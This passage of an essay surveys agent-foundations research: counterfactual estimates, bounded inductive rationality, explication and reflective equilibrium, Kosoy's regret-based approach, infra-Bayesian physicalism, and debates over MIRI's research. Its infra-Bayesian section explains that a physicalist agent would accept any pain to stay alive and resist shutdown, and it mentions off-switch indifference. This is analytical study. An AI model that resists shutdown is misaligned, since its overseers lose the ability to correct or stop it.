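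In Demski's own proposal, the agent still respects proofs but has two separate estimates. The first is what it expects on learning that it has crossed, and the second is what it expects would happen if it crossed. Suppose that the agent acts on the second estimate, and that a proof that crossing leads to an explosion changes only the first. If there were such a proof, the agent would still expect 10 points from crossing, so it would cross for a good reason. The troll would then leave the bridge alone, and the proof would be wrong. The Löbian argument therefore fails, no such proof exists, and the two estimates agree. This agreement matters to Demski because he argues that one can run a Dutch book against any agent whose two estimates differ.

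He had not found a rule that makes the estimates agree in practice, and experience alone may not make them agree. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box and gets $10, while believing that both boxes would have paid $11. The agent never sees what both boxes would have paid, so a trader that bets they would pay $1 can't collect, and the belief can last forever. The belief about the $10 note went untested in the same way.

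### Rewarding hypotheses that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the question of what reward untaken actions would have brought. It begins with a choice between two options that makes the question paradoxical. The first option has a reward of 1/2. The second has a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 if it doesn't. A program that knew both rewards would know which option it was going to choose, and the other option would have a higher reward. So no agent can know everything relevant to this choice and also choose the best option.

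The agent faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. A hypothesis also recommends an option and estimates its reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's estimate exceeds the agent's own infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by choosing the option it recommends, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the hypothesis's estimates by a total that grows without limit. The agent may therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis with higher estimates only if repeated tests show that those estimates are too high.

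Let the $5 be worth 1/2 and the $10 be worth 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be 1, and since it must not overestimate, it has to take the $10 on all but a vanishing fraction of days. Garrabrant's rich trader can't interfere, because a hypothesis predicts a reward only for the option it recommends and can't make the other options look worse.

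A computer can run such an agent by holding an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The winner makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/n in round n for the first on the list and a quarter of that for the second. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the allowances shrink quickly enough that the agent loses little reward to false promises. By round one million, the first hypothesis has received about 14.4. If it always promises 1 and delivers nothing, while the second reliably delivers 1/2, each failure costs the first about 1/2 or more, so it makes at most about 30 decisions.

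Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a computer can efficiently identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. It therefore learns to take the 1/2 in the paradoxical offer. It also learns to value gambles correctly when they depend on calculations instead of chance. Suppose it can choose between 0.6 and the value of a very late binary digit of π. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance with the available computing power, it learns to take the 0.6.

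In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box if the predictor is reliable, because following the hypothesis that recommends one box earns the promised reward. This doesn't hold in Demski's version, where the predictor can't foresee individual tests. If the agent took one box 99 per cent of the time, it would average about 9 points, but it would earn 9.9 each time it tested taking both. Following the hypothesis that recommends both boxes would earn the promised reward, so steady one-boxing would violate the criterion.

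The more usual standard for learners in such problems is regret, the gap between the reward an agent got and the reward its best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that minimising regret can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option B always gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes A gets 3/4, but B would have given 1, so its regret is 1/4. An agent that always takes B gets only 1/4, but A would have given the same, so it has no regret. Minimising regret therefore means giving up two thirds of the reward to make the rejected option worse. Their own criterion avoids this by assigning no reward to options the agent didn't take.

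The criterion is less decisive when two such agents play each other. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, either player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. The agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both of them more than 1 on average. They could meet the criterion by cooperating almost always or almost never, or with one of them getting nearly all of the benefit. Still, cooperation is possible for these agents, whereas many learning methods necessarily end in defection.

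The criterion also covers only the reward of the present decision and ignores how that decision affects later ones, so it doesn't apply to plans. Like the logical induction criterion, it guarantees nothing by any particular date. An agent that meets it must go on testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, and even 30 tests in a million rounds are too many if the test is to press a button that destroys the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues also ask whether a stronger version could make the agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are. At present an agent can meet the criterion without assigning probabilities to anything except its own rewards.

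## When a theorem and an intuition clash, which should give way?

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a different criterion after finding that minimising regret could make an agent lose two thirds of its reward. But when a proof showed that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, it made more sense to give up the intuition that averaging good forecasts is harmless. Theorists often make choices like these and seldom explain their rule for making them. Philosophers had developed two general accounts of how to make such choices before agent foundations existed.

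### Whales and fish

Rudolf Carnap gave one account in 1950, in which an "explication" replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use. Nobody can prove an explication correct, because the old concept is too vague for an exact comparison, but one explication can be better than another. Carnap judged explications by their similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A fruitful concept lets people state many general laws or theorems. Simplicity mattered least, and Carnap used it only to choose between concepts that did equally well on the other criteria.

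A concept need not closely match the one it replaces. People once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales, and nobody treats whales as a counterexample to it, because far more generalizations hold for the animals that remain.

By these standards, Pareto optimality is a poor explication of good action, since nothing useful follows from a property that every policy has. The logical induction criterion is much better, because it is exact and implies ten requirements that other people had proposed separately. A logical inductor can still give nonsensical probabilities for a billion days. Carnap might have compared this to the exclusion of whales from the zoological concept of fish, where the exact concept departs from the vague one but is worth having anyway. But zoologists didn't need their concept to include whales,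 whereas someone who wants sensible beliefs about unproved theorems within her lifetime can't get them from the criterion.

P. F. Strawson made a general version of this complaint in 1963. He thought offering an explication to someone puzzled by an ordinary concept was like giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap had asked theorists to first explain informally, with examples, which use of the old word they meant to replace. Doing so helps here, because the logical induction criterion is a good replacement for "learns about mathematics eventually" but a bad one for "has reasonable beliefs today".

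### Adjusting both sides

Nelson Goodman gave the other account in 1955. We justify a rule of inference by the particular inferences it allows, and we justify those inferences by the rule. If a rule leads to an inference we can't accept, we change the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, we give up the inference. John Rawls later applied the method to justice and called its end point reflective equilibrium.

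In the argument about constant prices in logical induction, one essay proposed weakening the criterion that constant prices fail, while Demski kept the criterion and decided that the failure was tolerable.

But two people can reach different equilibria. When the left-hand box contains a bomb, MacAskill keeps his judgement and rejects functional decision theory, while Demski keeps the policy and sets aside the judgement. Both sets of views are consistent, and Goodman's method doesn't determine which person should change their view.

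An equilibrium can also be plainly wrong. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people believe a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely, and still believe it after careful thought. These gamblers' rule agrees with their bets, just as Poe's principle about machines agreed with his judgement about chess. The gamblers lose money and a chess program refuted Poe's principle, but few cases in agent foundations offer such a clear test.

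### Asking only for what some agent can do

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has a stricter rule, which she defended in an online exchange with Demski in 2019. She begins with a property that an agent should have, rather than with how the agent thinks. The property is usually a regret bound, a proved limit on how far the agent's reward can fall short of what the best policy would have earned. She argues that we can only speculate about the inner workings of intelligent agents, but we should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, because something made us study them in the first place. If learning theory shows that no agent can have some property, she stops requiring it.

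This rule works well for Hutter's two doors. No agent can avoid hell in both environments, so blaming AIXI for failing is pointless. The rule is less decisive about the requirements that no logical reasoner can meet together, because it implies that we should drop at least one but not which. A criterion that some agent can meet is also not necessarily a good one, as Pareto optimality shows.

Demski worried that Kosoy's approach would leave out things that seem to be part of intelligence. For example, people can estimate how likely an unproved mathematical claim is to be true, and he wanted a theory of how to do that well. He conceded that attempts to model it easily lead to something infeasible, such as logical induction. He thought such a model at least gives us some idea of what doing well means, although people must be doing it some other way. Kosoy was not convinced that logic has much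 to do with earning reward, and thought that questions posed without a setting where an agent could learn might turn out to make no sense.

They used chess to test their disagreement. An agent might have enough experience to work out the rules of chess, but not enough to have learned good play by losing games. Demski argued that the agent then needs time to think, and that it can practise in its head. A criterion that counts only trials in the physical world seems to leave out what the agent learns this way.

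Kosoy answered with an idea she called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a computer and can choose which programs to run on it. Suppose a short program predicts the agent's surroundings correctly but takes an hour to run, and the agent has a minute to act. A much longer program gives the same answers in a second. The agent can discover the short program from a few observations but would need an enormous number to find the long one. In its spare time, though, it can use the computer to learn that the two programs agree, and then use the long, fast one when it has to act. Thinking beforehand thus earns the agent more reward, and a regret bound could in principle reflect the gain. Kosoy described the idea as half-baked and had not worked out the details.

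Demski eventually suggested that Kosoy took one notion of regret as given and looked for algorithms that kept it low, while he was still looking for the notion that captured what he wanted to understand. Kosoy denied this and said she did both. The example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows why the choice of notion matters. An agent that always takes option B has no regret if we compare its reward with what option A would have given in the same round, but a regret of 1/2 per round if we compare it with the reward of an agent that always takes A. A theorist can prove bounds on either quantity, but the second comparison is better because, intuitively, an agent should prefer the larger reward.

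### A theory in which nothing is worse than an empty universe

Kosoy's own programme has produced a clash between a theorem and an intuition. It arises in infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), she explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant to analyse learning agents without assuming that the true environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might require every even-numbered bit to copy the one before and leave the odd-numbered bits open.

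An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it chooses the action whose expected loss is lowest in the worst case. Suppose it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent. It loses 10 points if it gets wet and 5 if it carries an umbrella. An ordinary Bayesian who settles on 40 per cent expects to lose 4 points without the umbrella, and so leaves it at home. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the umbrella, because its expected loss without it could be as high as 6 points.

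In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) used this theory to place the agent inside the world. Their hypotheses describe the physical universe and the outputs of programs together. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the state of the world depends on the program's output. For example, suppose a lamp is on with a probability of 90 per cent if a program outputs 1, and 20 per cent if it outputs 0. The difference is 70 points, so the agent concludes that the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70 per cent.

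The agent locates itself in the world by looking for its own program, so its hypotheses don't need extra bits to specify a camera's location. Its losses depend only on which programs run and what they output. If it cares about people, it cares whether the universe runs the computations that make up their lives.

The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physical details might always reveal another computation. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore can't be relieved that something terrible is not happening. For example, suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, a pleasant green room and a painful red one. Slightly simplified, its losses change as follows.

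| Experiences the universe contains | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0 | 5 |
| Green room only | −1 | 4 |
| Red room only | 5 | 5 |
| Both rooms | 4 | 4 |

Each number in the last column is the highest intended loss among that row and any row that contains the same experiences and more. The designers wanted the agent to prefer no experience at all to the red room alone, but it is indifferent between them. It also doesn't treat adding the red room to the green one as a harm.

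Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle requires that an agent's loss never rise when the universe runs more computations, because losses that break this rule would have no effect. It implies that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, unconnected world can never make things worse overall. For a selfish physicalist agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself can do no harm. It would accept any amount of pain to stay alive, whereas AIXI with negative rewards kills itself at the first opportunity. This makes it hard to persuade the physicalist agent to shut down.

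Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that they would prefer nothing to exist. Kosoy and Appel admit that this preference seems coherent and offer four possible answers, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but people aren't perfect physicalists, since nothing in evolution required them to be. The second is that the formalism is wrong. The third is that people who would rather die than suffer assign some probability to an afterlife, because they have never died before and can't be certain what follows. The fourth is that we should accept the principle and its odd consequences.

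They also ask how much harm an AI system would do if it followed the principle while serving someone who didn't. The system would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but they think something must already have gone terribly wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. This is an argument that the clash would rarely matter, not that the principle is right. A year later Kosoy still called the clash the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something strange, but the theory remained her best guess.

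The principle eventually gave way. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a new bridge transform, with mathematics by Kosoy, that lets an agent conclude that the universe is not running a program. The transform allows this because it starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 as an easy way to escape the principle, but objected that it destroys a property they wanted, which is that learning more should only rule possibilities out.

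Ogren gives a small example of the loss, with one program that outputs 1 or 2 and only one possible state of the physical world. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes confidently that the program has no connection with physics. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the universe does run the program, a possibility it had excluded. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel expected that giving up this property would harm learning. Nobody has yet proved a regret bound for physicalist agents, so we don't know whether they were right, and by Kosoy's own rule the new version has yet to face its main test.

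### Theories for clearing up confusion

Researchers at MIRI often answer objections to an ideal reasoner by saying that nobody should build it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked four of its own advisers and eight outside experts to review some of MIRI's recent papers anonymously. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the work was meant to fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. He has compared AI researchers to people who want to build a space rocket before anyone has invented calculus. They may eventually get something off the planet with enough explosives, but they won't get it right the first time.

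One reviewer expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. Soares agreed that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he argued that if their rules of thumb approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. His argument is plausible for an agent that never tests its belief about the ten dollars, since an approximation that uses less computation could easily fail to test it too. It is less convincing at the troll's bridge, where a simple reinforcement learner can keep crossing forever while a more sophisticated agent finds a proof and stops.

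Soares also published an email in which Yudkowsky says progress in this field mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity. His example is an AI's off switch. People used to joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong then proposed giving an AI system goals that would make it indifferent to whether anyone pressed it. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky counts it as a large step forward because students who know about it can see that the problem is open. He expects any technique that ends up in a real system to have a very simple core, and thinks the complicated parts of a theory won't carry over.

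On this view a theorist can learn a great deal from a criterion that turns out to be wrong. But if failures count as progress, it is hard to say what would count against the research. Soares hoped outsiders could judge it by its record of solving problems, and he offered one example. One of the reviewed papers kept probabilities logically consistent, so that those of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. Another picked up statistical patterns, such as how often each digit occurs in π. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither was compelling alone. But the simplest ways of doing the two things were incompatible, and trying to combine them led that same year to the logical induction criterion, which improved on both but was not a working system.

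One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected to the kind of guarantee these papers provide. A system that misses a pattern could still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. Meeting a criterion about the distant future, meanwhile, doesn't stop a system from being certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would revise that belief with more computing time. The adviser wanted to know whether a system behaves reasonably now, and preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common way to train programs with rewards, tends to overestimate how good situations are. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it also made the trained systems perform better. Soares thought this was good research, but that plenty of other people could do it.

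He traced the disagreement to two other matters, neither of which is settled by any theorem about ideal reasoners. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without understanding in principle how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

Open Philanthropy had already expressed "strong reservations" about MIRI's research when Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, returned to the subject in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey accepted that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that powerful AI could do serious harm, but he doubted that better theories of this kind would be useful in the systems people actually build. As he summarised MIRI's case, designers without a good theory will make many mistakes, and even minor ones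 could be catastrophic in an advanced system. MIRI's side replied with an example from the early 1970s, when the C programming language began marking the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice looked trivial, but it still causes security holes today. The example shows that small early decisions can matter, but programmers learned how much this one mattered by using the language.

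### What could show that a definition is wrong?

One of the 2016 reviewers found gaps in a proof, and Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, published clarifications to fill them. Another reviewer, who had to judge a theorem's importance, called this largely "a subjective question". Mathematicians know how to correct a proof, but it is much less clear how to correct a definition of good reasoning.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argues that the field is neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. Mathematicians may study whatever axioms they like, but agent foundations is about something real. Scientists run experiments, but Altair has never felt the need for one while working on a theorem. The powerful agents that the field is about don't exist yet, and building one to see what it does would be far too dangerous. Altair believes that we already have the information we need about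 agents and only have to understand it.

The model for this is the theory of computation. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out much of it without knowing about transistors, once they had the idea of a computing machine. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computability in very different ways, and their definitions all picked out the same functions, which provided a check on the theory without a laboratory. Definitions of a good decision have not converged in this way. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory are all fairly precise, but they recommend different acts.

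In the longest reply to Altair's essay, a commenter argued that for every mathematical model that captures something about the world, many equally elegant ones don't, and only observations can separate them. The commenter thought computation might be a rare exception, but also argued that there are agents to observe. People and current AI systems are partly like ideal agents and partly not, and anybody can easily test the AI systems. A theory of agents should explain which parts are which, and nobody can find that out by proving theorems.

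Altair answered that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions match the world while forming conjectures, and intends to apply the theory once there is one. After more than three years of work, Altair had no theory to test yet and would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

Both sides can point to cases in their favour. Leike and Hutter needed no experiment to show that Pareto optimality is empty, and a hypothetical trader was enough to expose the problem with constant prices. A proof can show that a definition admits something absurd or excludes something sensible, but this works only where people already agree about what is absurd. No proof will establish whether simple universes contain schemers who want to mislead us, or whether real learning systems resemble the agents in the theorems.

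Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which critics say physicists can't test at any energy they can reach. Altair replied that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the commenter asked to see some. A third participant offered an earlier prediction that large language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from the universal distribution without special training, and apparently they are. Another researcher had found that training on similar artificial data makes a model better at predicting ordinary text. The participant called the connection very loose. If it holds up, it is evidence that language models behave somewhat like Solomonoff induction. It doesn't show whether Solomonoff's error bound is the right standard for a predictor, and a model that shared Solomonoff induction's strengths might also share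 its weaknesses.

Some commenters thought that the form of the eventual theory still had to be discovered. One cited the surprisingly regular way that energy use per kilogram falls as animals get larger. Researchers noticed this pattern first and later derived it mathematically from the networks that carry supplies around the body. Richard Ngo, whose earlier scepticism the longest reply had quoted, wrote that he had changed his mind. He had once criticised people for reasoning about intelligence as if it were physics, but now thought that even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics.
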